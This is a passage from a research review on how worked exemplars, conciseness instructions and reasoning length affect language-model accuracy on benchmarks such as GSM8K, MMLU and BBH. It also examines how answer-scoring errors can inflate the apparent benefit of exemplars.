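Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. When Qwen2.5-7B answered a randomly chosen GSM8K question, the weights in one part of the final layer were low for the exemplars and high for the instruction and the test question. Averages for each layer showed a similar pattern. A solution from R1 received slightly more attention than an ordinary exemplar, but did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

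They concluded that the model largely ignores exemplars. Attention weights are weak evidence for this, because earlier layers can carry information from the exemplars into the tokens of the question, where later layers can use it. The conclusion also conflicts with their finding that exemplars change how replies end. Their results better support the narrower claim that these models take the answer format from exemplars but gain little from the reasoning in them.

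### Older and smaller models

Even with corrected scoring, exemplars clearly helped LLaMA2-7B, the original Qwen-7B and the very small LLaMA3.2-1B. The somewhat larger LLaMA3.2-3B did best without exemplars, as did Qwen2.5-1.5B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weak models benefit from seeing the steps because they lack reasoning patterns that newer models have learned in training.

This fits the results from 2022, when the GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues tested scored eight points higher on GSM8K with worked exemplars than with the step-by-step instruction. It also helps explain why researchers came to regard exemplars as a way to improve reasoning. However, part of the weak models' gain in the newer study could still come from format, because the corrected program looks for a box and a weak model may omit the box unless the prompt includes examples.

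Some researchers have used exemplars only for formatting. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had planned to test Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models on GSM8K without exemplars. The models replied in several sentences when the grading program needed a bare number, so Battle and Gollapudi added solved examples. Four was the smallest number of examples that consistently produced the right format, and the replies still needed considerable cleanup.

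### Format in earlier experiments

The idea that exemplars mainly convey format goes back to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, in which Min, Lyu and colleagues tested 12 models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the exemplars' answers with random ones from the permitted set lowered performance by no more than five points on average. Performance fell much more when the exemplars showed only questions or only answers, and the models then did about as well as with no exemplars, or worse.

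MetaICL, a model specially trained to learn from exemplars, kept 95% of their benefit on classification tasks even when the exemplars paired random sentences with random answers. That training makes the result an extreme case. GPT-J, which had no such training, lost almost ten points on classification when every answer in the exemplars was wrong.

The software in these experiments compared the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted answers and took the highest. Every prediction was therefore readable, and "format" did not refer to whether a program could read the reply. The exemplars improved the predictions themselves, even when the exemplars' answers were wrong. This supports the view that exemplars can be useful without being correct, but it is not evidence of a scoring error.

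Min and colleagues did not test written reasoning, but they mention a follow-up by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh that did. In the follow-up, wrong equations in the exemplars did less harm than expected, but swapping in the reasoning from a different exemplar lowered performance significantly. So the content of the reasoning mattered to some extent for those older models.

The way answers were scored may have affected the cross-subject test by Kojima and colleagues, who put common-sense exemplars in front of maths questions. With these exemplars, the model did almost as well on the multiple-choice AQUA-RAT test as with the step-by-step instruction alone. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, it did far worse, scoring 27.0% with the exemplars and 78.7% with the instruction alone.

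The model could therefore solve most MultiArith problems, but its score with the mismatched exemplars didn't reflect this. The scoring program looked for a number after "The answer is", but the common-sense exemplars ended with a letter, so a reply that did the arithmetic correctly and then chose a letter would have counted as wrong. The scores alone don't show whether the exemplars made the reasoning worse or only changed the form of the answer.

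*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) offers some evidence that exemplars do improve the reasoning. Exemplars from unrelated tasks, such as coin flips, sometimes came close to exemplars from the right task and clearly beat zero-shot CoT. The paper attributes this to the structure of the exemplars' reasoning and suggests that zero-shot reasoning wanders too much. But even unrelated exemplars can show a model how to finish a reply, so easier scoring might account for part of the gain.

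### The same replies scored in two ways

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues measured the scoring effect directly in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. The paper appeared in August 2026, but they describe it as concurrent with the work by Cheng and colleagues, and they tested models from 2024. Their result is therefore a separate check on the same generation of models and doesn't show whether the effect holds for 2026 models.

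They gave models randomly chosen exemplars from GSM8K's training set and extracted the answers in two ways. The first was to search by program for "####" followed by a number, which is how GSM8K's own solutions end. The second was to ask the model to restate its final answer as a single number. The table shows accuracy in percent. Within each row, both scores for a model come from the same solutions.

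| Exemplars | Qwen2.5-7B, "####" rule | Qwen2.5-7B, restated answer | Llama 3.1 8B, "####" rule | Llama 3.1 8B, restated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 10.6 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 | 51.6 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 | 72.9 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 |

Under the "####" rule, Qwen seems to improve by 78 points as the number of exemplars grows from 1 to 16, but its score on the restated answers declines slightly. With one exemplar, the rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of Qwen's replies. When Pushkin and colleagues added an instruction about the answer format, Qwen's score under the rule with one exemplar rose from 3.0% to 83.3%.

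Human-written exemplars also did worse than zero-shot CoT. The next table shows each model's best accuracy, in percent, with any number of exemplars. Mistral trained Mathstral for mathematics.

| Model | Question only | Zero-shot CoT | Human-written exemplars | Model's own solutions as exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
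| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. The last column supports this, since all three models did better with solutions they had written themselves in response to the step-by-step instruction. Llama also scored three points above zero-shot CoT, though only with sixteen exemplars, which is modest evidence that well-matched exemplars can still improve a recent model's reasoning.

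Human-written exemplars also brought Llama a real gain, raising its accuracy from 67.3% with the question alone to about 80%. The "####" rule can't explain this gain, because the gain also appears in the restated answers. The exemplars probably led Llama to reason before it answered. In one published reply to the question alone, it began with "16 liters", worked out the correct total of 15, and then went back to its first answer. "Let's think step by step" was just as effective as the exemplars, so their benefit depends heavily on which zero-shot prompt researchers compare them with.

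### How much scoring could explain

Comparing the token study with published scores gives an upper limit for its scoring effect. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists GSM8K results for the same three models. The table shows accuracy in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Model | Zero-shot CoT, token study | Few-shot CoT, token study | Qwen report | Gain from exemplars | Zero-shot CoT below Qwen report |
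|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 | 87.6 | 94.8 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.1 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 5.3 | 11.8 |

For every model, the gap between the zero-shot score and the higher published score is larger than the gain from adding exemplars. If scoring errors caused most of that gap, they could account for the entire gain. Their effect may be smaller, though, because Qwen's developers may also have used better prompts.

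Even the few-shot scores in the token study look low. With eight exemplars, the two tuned Qwen models scored lower than their base versions did with four exemplars in the developers' own tests (90.2% and 92.9%). The token study's scoring may have missed correct answers in the few-shot condition too. The exemplars may also have lowered accuracy, as they did in the study by Pushkin and colleagues.

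The results with answer-only exemplars are some evidence that worked exemplars do more than make answers easier to score. Both kinds show how to present an answer, so they should have helped about equally if presentation were all that mattered. But answer-only exemplars raised GSM8K accuracy by only about two points over the question alone, while worked exemplars raised it by about six. However, the models kept writing long replies after seeing bare answers, so they may not have copied the answer format either.

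Sypherd and colleagues credit the gain from exemplars to better reasoning. But they left out format instructions, partly so that the exemplars could help by showing the format. Cheng and colleagues found no general gain for Qwen2.5 models once the prompt specified a format and the scoring program read that format. Easier scoring therefore probably explains most of the gain on GSM8K, at least for the Qwen models.

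BBH's answers take more varied forms than GSM8K's numbers, which leaves more room for scoring errors. Without a test that corrects for these errors, we can't tell how much they contributed to the gain on BBH.

### The 32B model's low MMLU score

Scoring may also explain why Qwen 32B scored 11 points lower than Qwen 14B when both received only the MMLU questions. In the developers' tests on MMLU-redux, a re-checked version of the benchmark, the larger model scored 83.9% and the smaller one 80.0%. The larger model also scored higher in the token study when the prompt included the step-by-step instruction, so it did not lack the knowledge.

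*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) documents a similar reversal. A pattern-matching program ranked Gemma 3 27B above Qwen3 32B on MMLU, while human judges and an AI judge ranked Qwen higher. Models format their answers differently, for example in bold, in italics or in a box, and one set of patterns does not match all these formats equally well.

Scoring could explain the whole gap between the two Qwen2.5 models only if the program missed about 170 more correct answers from the 32B model than from the 14B model, out of 1,531 questions. That is a lot, but the 32B model wrote longer replies and may have phrased its answers differently. The other likely explanation is that the 32B model named an option before reasoning. Reading its replies that were marked wrong could show which explanation is right, since many will settle on the correct option if scoring was at fault, but will open with a wrong option and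 then justify it if the model answered too early.

### Regrading the replies

Sypherd and colleagues released all the models' replies, so researchers can check the scoring without running the models again. On GSM8K, across the three models, the scoring program marked about 770 zero-shot CoT replies and 520 few-shot CoT replies as wrong. One person could read all of these in a few days.

Exemplars raise Qwen 14B's score by 75 questions. The program rejected 239 of its zero-shot replies and 164 of its few-shot replies. The gain would disappear if the rejected zero-shot replies contained 75 more correct answers than the rejected few-shot replies. A sample of the replies marked right is also worth checking, because the extracted number can match the correct answer by luck.

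A better answer-extraction program could make most answers easy to score without exemplars. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) used a program that looks for a boxed answer first and tries other patterns if it finds none. In a hand check of 500 replies, the program extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

Regrading would show how much of the gain came from scoring, but a new experiment would test more fairly whether exemplars improve reasoning. It would give every prompt the same answer-format instruction, with and without worked exemplars, on both GSM8K and BBH. *ABCD* (2026) found that most models followed such instructions in about 98% of their replies to multiple-choice questions. If worked exemplars still raised accuracy when nearly every answer was readable, better reasoning would be the most likely cause.

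## Using exemplars to shorten reasoning

Exemplars can make replies shorter and cheaper, whether or not they improve accuracy. On some maths-specialised models, they work much better than telling the model to be brief, but general-purpose models often respond just as well to a carefully worded instruction. Either method can lower accuracy if it shortens the reasoning too far.

### Correct solutions below the default length

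In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) measured how much the length of a model's correct solutions varies. They tested five aligned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two of which specialise in mathematics. Each model wrote 16 solutions to every question in GSM8K's training set, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They defined a model's default length for a question as the average length of its correct solutions.

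They then divided the length of each correct solution by this average, which puts easy and hard questions on the same scale. If a model's correct solutions to a question average 200 tokens, a 120-token solution has a relative length of 60%.

Many correct solutions were well below the default length. DeepSeekMath-7B was the tersest of the five models, but 8.37% of its correct solutions were less than half its average length. Reasoning models vary similarly. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several attempts at a question was 25% to 50% shorter than a randomly chosen one, and usually more accurate.

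The "default" prompt in this work included instructions to reason step by step and to give the answer in the form "The answer is", so the baseline is closer to zero-shot CoT than to what a model writes with no instructions.

### Asking for brevity

Munkhbat and colleagues next tried to shorten solutions by changing the instructions. The table shows average output tokens on the GSM8K test set, with accuracy in brackets. In the "compact wording" prompt, they asked for fewer words and more compact expressions. For the last row, they used eight human-written exemplars and no instructions.

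| Prompt | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | DeepSeekMath 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 (65.4%) | 220 (77.3%) | 301 (84.4%) | 182 (80.4%) | 306 (82.8%) |
| "Be concise" | 163 (64.2%) | 168 (78.2%) | 258 (83.8%) | 181 (80.7%) | 304 (82.9%) |
| Compact wording | 145 (62.6%) | 144 (79.2%) | 146 (78.8%) | 182 (80.6%) | 304 (82.5%) |
| 100-word limit | 130 (56.5%) | 130 (71.7%) | 69 (63.8%) | 173 (77.4%) | 298 (81.7%) |
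| Eight exemplars | 155 (59.7%) | 115 (77.7%) | 234 (78.1%) | 142 (81.3%) | 111 (79.0%) |

Adding "Be concise" to the default prompt cut length by 11.5% on average, with almost no change in accuracy. The 100-word limit cut length by 32%, but accuracy fell by 10% relative to the default. Both averages combine three general-purpose models and two maths models. When told to be concise, the general-purpose models shortened their replies by 14% to 24%, and the maths models by less than 1%.

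The 100-word prompt left out the request to write "The answer is", so scoring errors may have caused some of its lost accuracy. They probably didn't cause most of it, because a more detailed instruction that kept that request cut length by about as much and still lowered relative accuracy by 8%.

Another method was to ask the model to estimate how many tokens it needed and then tell it to stay within that number. Average length rose by 21%. Qwen2.5-Math used 610 tokens, almost exactly twice its default, so it probably solved each problem twice, once during the estimation step and once to answer.

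Larger models follow such instructions more reliably. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested 31 prompts on maths questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and other sets. "Be concise" cut GPT-4o's output from 586 tokens to 415 and its accuracy from 81% to 80%. Telling it not to use proper grammar cut the output further, to 189 tokens, with 79% accuracy. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 74% to 68%, so the best wording depends on the model.

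Tests from 2026 also show large differences between models. In *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a conciseness instruction shortened replies by 17.5% for Mistral-7B and 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, with an average of 45.3% across three models. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) found that an explicit length budget gave one model the best balance of accuracy and length, while another lost less accuracy when asked for concise, draft-like steps.

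The effect on accuracy varies too. In *BenchOverflow* (2026), a reminder to be concise lowered the share of fully correct answers, often because answers became only partly correct. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) instead reports that limits of 10 to 50 words raised the accuracy of four large models by 26 percentage points. That gain applies only to 115 of 1,485 problems, which Hakim selected because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Scores on problems chosen for past failures tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, so the gain is weak evidence of how brevity affects accuracy on ordinary questions.

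Models are particularly poor at meeting numerical targets for reasoning length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy on GSM8K was about the same both times. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that prompts could influence reasoning length, but that stating a token budget did not reliably enforce it.

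### Eight exemplars against 256 samples

The phrase "Be concise" comes from a method that also used an exemplar. In *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained one solved example, with either verbose reasoning or concise reasoning and the phrase "Be concise". The concise version made replies 48.7% shorter, about four times the reduction that Munkhbat and colleagues got from the phrase alone. The studies used different models and questions, but the gap suggests that the exemplar caused much of the reduction. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same, while GPT-3.5's fell by 27.69% on the two maths tests.

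Munkhbat and colleagues tested exemplars without the phrase. They took the eight short ones that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 and presented them as earlier turns of a conversation. For comparison, they also had the models write many solutions without exemplars and kept the shortest correct one for each question. Each further reduction in length required multiplying the number of samples. Even the shortest of 256 samples was longer, on average, than the correct solutions that models wrote after seeing the eight exemplars.

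On the GSM8K test set, the exemplars reduced average length to 64.4% of the default length and accuracy to 96.2% of the default accuracy. The most striking change was in Qwen2.5-Math, which no instruction had affected much. With exemplars, its replies shrank from 306 tokens to 111, and its accuracy fell by less than four points.

For general-purpose models, exemplars had no such advantage. Gemma and Qwen2.5-3B wrote shorter and slightly more accurate replies with the compact-wording instruction than with exemplars. Llama's replies were shorter with exemplars but a little less accurate. The good average result for exemplars therefore depends heavily on the two maths models. The researchers did put some effort into finding an instruction that worked, refining its wording on a smaller Llama model.

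The same eight exemplars worked less well on MATH, probably because they are simple word problems and MATH's questions come from competitions. Llama's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 30.0%. With concise exemplars that GPT-4o wrote for MATH questions, Llama scored 42.6%, and the average accuracy of all five models was no lower than the default.

### Making the shorter style permanent

Exemplars take up space in every prompt, so Munkhbat and colleagues used them to create training data instead:

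1. For each training question, the model wrote one solution with eight GPT-4o exemplars in the prompt and 16 solutions without exemplars.
2. The researchers kept the shortest correct solution.
3. They trained the model on the question and this solution, leaving out the exemplars.

After this training, the models needed no exemplars. Their average length on GSM8K was 73.15% of the default, and their relative accuracy was 99.94%. When the models wrote 16 solutions instead of one in the first step, using exemplars, length fell to 64.25% and relative accuracy to 97.0%.

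These results are slightly better than those from prompting alone, where the same GPT-4o exemplars gave 77.9% of the default length and 97.5% of the default accuracy. The difference seems to come from the 16 extra solutions in the first step, because without them the trained models did about as well as models with exemplars in the prompt. The extra solutions include correct answers to some hard questions that the model gets wrong when it imitates short exemplars.

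In one GSM8K question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model has to find the total. Before the training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote out a plan, put a heading on each of three steps, and restated the quantities from the question. After the training, it left all of this out and only calculated that the white fibre came to 1 bolt, added 2 + 1 = 3, and gave its answer.

Training on human-written solutions made replies even shorter, at 55% of the default length, but relative accuracy fell to 84%. Training on bare answers cut replies to about three tokens and lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 19.7%.

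The bare-answer result shows that imitating direct answers can stop an aligned model from writing out its reasoning. It doesn't show that aligned models learned to write out reasoning by imitating worked solutions, because the researchers started with aligned models, not base models.

### Exemplars with more steps

Earlier researchers had wanted longer reasoning. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022), Fu, Peng and colleagues chose the eight GSM8K training examples with the most steps, counting each line of a solution as a step. These averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the exemplars by Wei and colleagues and 2.8 for randomly chosen ones.

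With the longer exemplars, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored 55.4% on GSM8K, up from 48.1% with the usual eight. OpenAI's programming model Codex rose from 61.0% to 66.6%. Codex gained much more on MathQA, another set of maths problems, rising from 29.3% to 47.3%. However, random examples from MathQA's own training set reached 40.5%, so most of that gain came from using relevant examples rather than from choosing complex ones.

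Longer exemplars also increase the total amount of reasoning in the prompt, so Fu and colleagues held the total number of steps constant. Eight exemplars with nine steps each gave 58.5% accuracy on a 200-question GSM8K sample, while 24 exemplars with three steps each gave 51%. Making each step wordier helped only up to a point. The model's own solutions also had more steps after complex exemplars, so a model can imitate both long and short reasoning. Smaller models did not gain meaningfully from complex exemplars.

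Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, kept the same exemplars but lengthened the reasoning in them. They used GPT-4 to add up to five kinds of step, such as rereading the question, summarising progress and checking the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.7% to 70.1% with human-written exemplars, and from 65.8% to 78.8% with exemplars whose reasoning a model had written. When GPT-4 instead merged pairs of sentences, accuracy dropped to roughly the level of prompting without exemplars.

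These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Jin and colleagues reported results for the number of added steps that worked best on each test. The experiment also can't show that length itself raised accuracy, because the added steps included rereading and checking, which may provide useful structure, as Wang and Reid (2026) point out in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*

Jin and colleagues also put a mistake in each exemplar, saw little effect on arithmetic, and concluded that length matters more than correctness. Their published example is a weak test of this. It contains the false equation 10 + 8 = 48, but the next sentence gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48, so a model could easily learn the right method from it.

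Adding the instruction "you must think more steps" to the usual step-by-step request also raised GPT-3.5's GSM8K score, from 64.1% to 76.1%, nearly as high as the best result with longer exemplars.

Newer models seem to need long exemplars less. Cheng and colleagues found almost no benefit from many-step exemplars on Qwen2.5 models once they had corrected the scoring. Short exemplars limited GPT-3's performance in 2022, but Munkhbat and colleagues used the same kind of exemplar in 2025 to shorten replies, with a relative drop in accuracy of about 4%.

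### Chain of Draft

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told the model to think step by step but use at most five words for each step, and they wrote short exemplars in the same style. In one, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. The entire working is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

They also ran the method without exemplars, which shows the effect of the instruction alone. The table gives average output tokens on GSM8K, with accuracy in brackets.

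| Model | Style | With exemplars | Without exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary CoT | 205 (95.4%) | 278 (94.8%) |
| GPT-4o | Draft | 44 (91.1%) | 76 (84.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary CoT | 190 (95.8%) | 249 (90.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Draft | 40 (91.4%) | 74 (65.5%) |

With exemplars, drafts used about a fifth as many tokens as ordinary reasoning, and each model's accuracy was around four points lower. Without exemplars, the instruction still made replies at least 70% shorter, but Claude's accuracy fell to 65.5%, only 3.6 points above its score when it answered directly.

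Xu and colleagues hypothesize that models need examples to write good drafts of this kind because they have seen few in training. Drafts may also have been harder to grade without exemplars, although ordinary reasoning lost at most about five points without them.

Small models lost much more accuracy with drafts. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 52.5% with them and 70.7% with ordinary reasoning.

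### How short an exemplar can be

A test from July 2026 suggests that most of the reasoning in exemplars can be cut without lowering accuracy. In *ThinkLog*, Kusama, Shu and colleagues (2026) had a lightly tuned GPT-3.5 add log statements, lines that record what a program is doing, to code. They first showed the model a similar piece of code with its log statement and the reasons for it. Reasoning of under 100 tokens worked about as well as the original 328, but reasoning of under 50 lowered accuracy. These thresholds may not apply elsewhere, since the test used one older model on a specialised task.

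The length of the whole prompt also matters. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) gave models a solved paraphrase of each test problem, then padded the prompt by repeating the paraphrase or adding unrelated examples. Models did worse with the longer prompts than with the concise one, and sometimes answered the question in an exemplar instead of the test problem. In *GRAD* (2025), short, focused exemplars led to more concise replies, and fewer replies hit the 256-token limit before finishing.

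### Why showing may work where asking fails

Nobody has directly tested why Qwen2.5-Math follows exemplars but ignores instructions. Copying a pattern may rely on pretraining, while following instructions relies on later training. Further training on huge numbers of maths solutions in one style could then make a model use that style regardless of the instructions, but leave it able to copy a pattern. Munkhbat and colleagues similarly suspect that specialised models respond less to instructions internally, but they did not examine this.

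Exemplars also show a model what to leave out, whereas "be concise" doesn't specify whether to drop the headings, the restated question or the intermediate sums. A model that drops the sums loses the part it needs, and the lollipop exemplar shows that the equations should stay. This would explain why Claude's drafts improved so much with exemplars, even though they became shorter.

A word limit is also difficult because the model has to plan the length of its reply before it is clear how much working the problem needs. Under the 100-word limit, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 69 tokens, far fewer than allowed, and lost 21 points of accuracy. With an exemplar, it could copy the style of each step and write as many steps as the problem required.

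However, exemplars don't always control length. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same ordinary CoT exemplars on a test of sports knowledge, GPT-4o averaged 29 tokens and Claude averaged 189. With the five-word instruction and exemplars written as drafts, Claude averaged 14 tokens and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%.

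## Whether more words make answers more accurate

Worked exemplars can shorten a model's reply by a third without lowering its accuracy, so some of what aligned models write by default probably adds little to accuracy. Writing out reasoning helps most in mathematics and formal logic, where calculations and checks seem to provide most of the benefit. Restating or elaborating the same steps adds little. Meaningless extra tokens also help some recent models, but on maths problems they help much less than real reasoning.

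### Where written reasoning helps

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues compared zero-shot CoT with direct answering, where the prompt tells the model to answer immediately. They tested 14 aligned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on 20 datasets. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Type of question | Direct answer | Zero-shot CoT | Difference |
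|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning, such as formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Informal reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

Published results showed the same pattern. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at conferences in 2024. CoT raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

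MMLU mixes mathematics with subjects such as history and law, so its questions were split by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain in accuracy. Because the sign can appear in the reply, the split depends partly on what the model wrote. It still mostly separates mathematics from the rest, since a history question seldom leads to an equation.

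Sypherd and colleagues found larger gains on MMLU, between 5 and 19 points, when they added the step-by-step instruction to the bare question. The 4-point gain for knowledge questions in the table also covers easier science tests, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. However, Sprague and colleagues adapted their answer-extraction program to each model and dataset, and their direct-answer prompt made clear when to answer. Their smaller gain is therefore consistent with the suspicion that missed or premature answers may have lowered the question-only scores in the token study.

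To find out why written reasoning helps so much with mathematics, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. On GSM8K, for example, a model first wrote a plan as a short Python program. The model then either gave the answer directly or worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program instead. Having a plan produced only a small part of the gain, and working through it produced most of the rest. Using the interpreter was usually more accurate still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results, and common-sense questions involve few of these.

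Worked exemplars performed about as well as the step-by-step instruction, and they hardly changed which datasets gained from reasoning. The exception was a team-assignment puzzle with a complicated last step that was clearer in the exemplars than in the instructions. This agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found on GSM8K and MATH after correcting the scoring.

### Gains outside mathematics in later models

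Later results only partly support this. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on replies from a much larger model whose thinking mode they could switch on or off. For the same prompts, half the models learned from ordinary replies and half from replies with long reasoning. The table shows their accuracy in percent after training on general-purpose prompts.

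| Type of question | 3B, ordinary | 3B, reasoning | 14B, ordinary | 14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, open answer | 39.9 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 74.7 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 60.3 | 70.9 | 76.2 | 90.9 |
| General, open answer | 52.2 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| General, multiple choice | 72.0 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Accuracy rose most in mathematics, but it also rose by 4 to 13 points on the general questions, which included reading comprehension and common sense. Part of the gain may come from better training data rather than from reasoning at test time, because the larger model that wrote the reasoning group's training answers presumably gave better ones with its thinking switched on. The reasoning models also needed more computation because they wrote 7 to 15 times as much. For the same amount of computation, a bigger model trained on ordinary replies usually did at least as well.

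Reasoning can even help a model remember simple facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B factual questions, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, with thinking on and off. All three models did better with thinking on. Questions that needed several steps gained no more than simple ones, although the test contained few multi-step questions. The rule that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic therefore describes the chat models of 2024 better than the reasoning models that followed.

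### Content or computation

Written reasoning could make answers more accurate because later tokens can draw on the facts and intermediate results in earlier ones. It could also help because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the token's content. If the benefit comes from the extra computation, meaningless text of the same length should help about as much as real reasoning.

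Filler text did not help older models. Wei and colleagues found no gain from rows of dots in 2022. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a similar test, in which dots replaced the model's own reasoning, up to the length of its longest chain of thought in 100 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues report that this had no effect either. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match real reasoning on certain tasks, but only after models were specially trained to use it. Unlike filler, written steps also extend the range of problems that a model of this type can solve in principle.

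Some recent models do benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, or 51% when the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the problem. Using 300 words of dummy Latin instead worked equally well. Opus 4.5 got 90.6% right when it could reason normally, so filler added about 6 points, compared with about 45 from reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 barely improved with filler. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%.

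For factual recall, the extra computation seems to matter more. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on 1,000 factual questions was 20.6% with thinking off, 26.2% with the repeated sentence, and 27.9% with real reasoning. A single "Let me think." gave lower accuracy than many repetitions, so the gain did not come only from being in thinking mode. Repetition raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens, after which more repetition lowered it.

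They nevertheless attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to its content, because real reasoning had a clearer lead on their main measure, whether any of up to 100 attempts was right. To test content separately, they extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For instance, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model at first named the wrong man, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine.

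On GSM8K, content clearly matters more than computation. Wang and Reid gave six models a solution that stopped just before the final step, and compared three versions of it:

| Version | Approximate length | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Terse solution | 19 words | 5 to 73 points higher than with no solution |
| Terse solution with irrelevant padding | 119 words | From 2.5 points lower to 4.9 points higher than the terse solution |
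| Fuller explanation | 139 words | 2 to 25 points higher than the padded solution |

Nineteen words of reasoning therefore produced most of the gain in accuracy for several models. Fuller explanations raised accuracy further, but padding had almost no effect.

### Why long answers look worse in raw data

A model's longer replies are usually wrong more often than its shorter ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual finding as an upside-down U, with accuracy rising as reasoning gets longer and then falling. But models write more on problems they find hard, and this alone can make length look harmful.

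Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, however long its reply is. Its replies are mostly short for easy questions and long for hard ones.

| Questions | Short replies, right | Long replies, right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

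Short replies look 30 points better overall, although length made no difference to any question. Forcing this model to be brief would gain nothing.

Language models write more on harder questions. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues split competition problems into three groups by how often a model solved them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs averaged 5,300 thinking tokens on the easiest group and 15,700 on the hardest.

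Comparing attempts at the same question removes this effect, but the long attempts still did worse. Hassid and colleagues had a later version of R1 attempt each problem 20 times. The shortest attempts were right 83.3% of the time and the longest 58.9%. On the hardest third of a set of graduate-level science questions, however, right answers were at least as long as wrong ones for all four models they tested.

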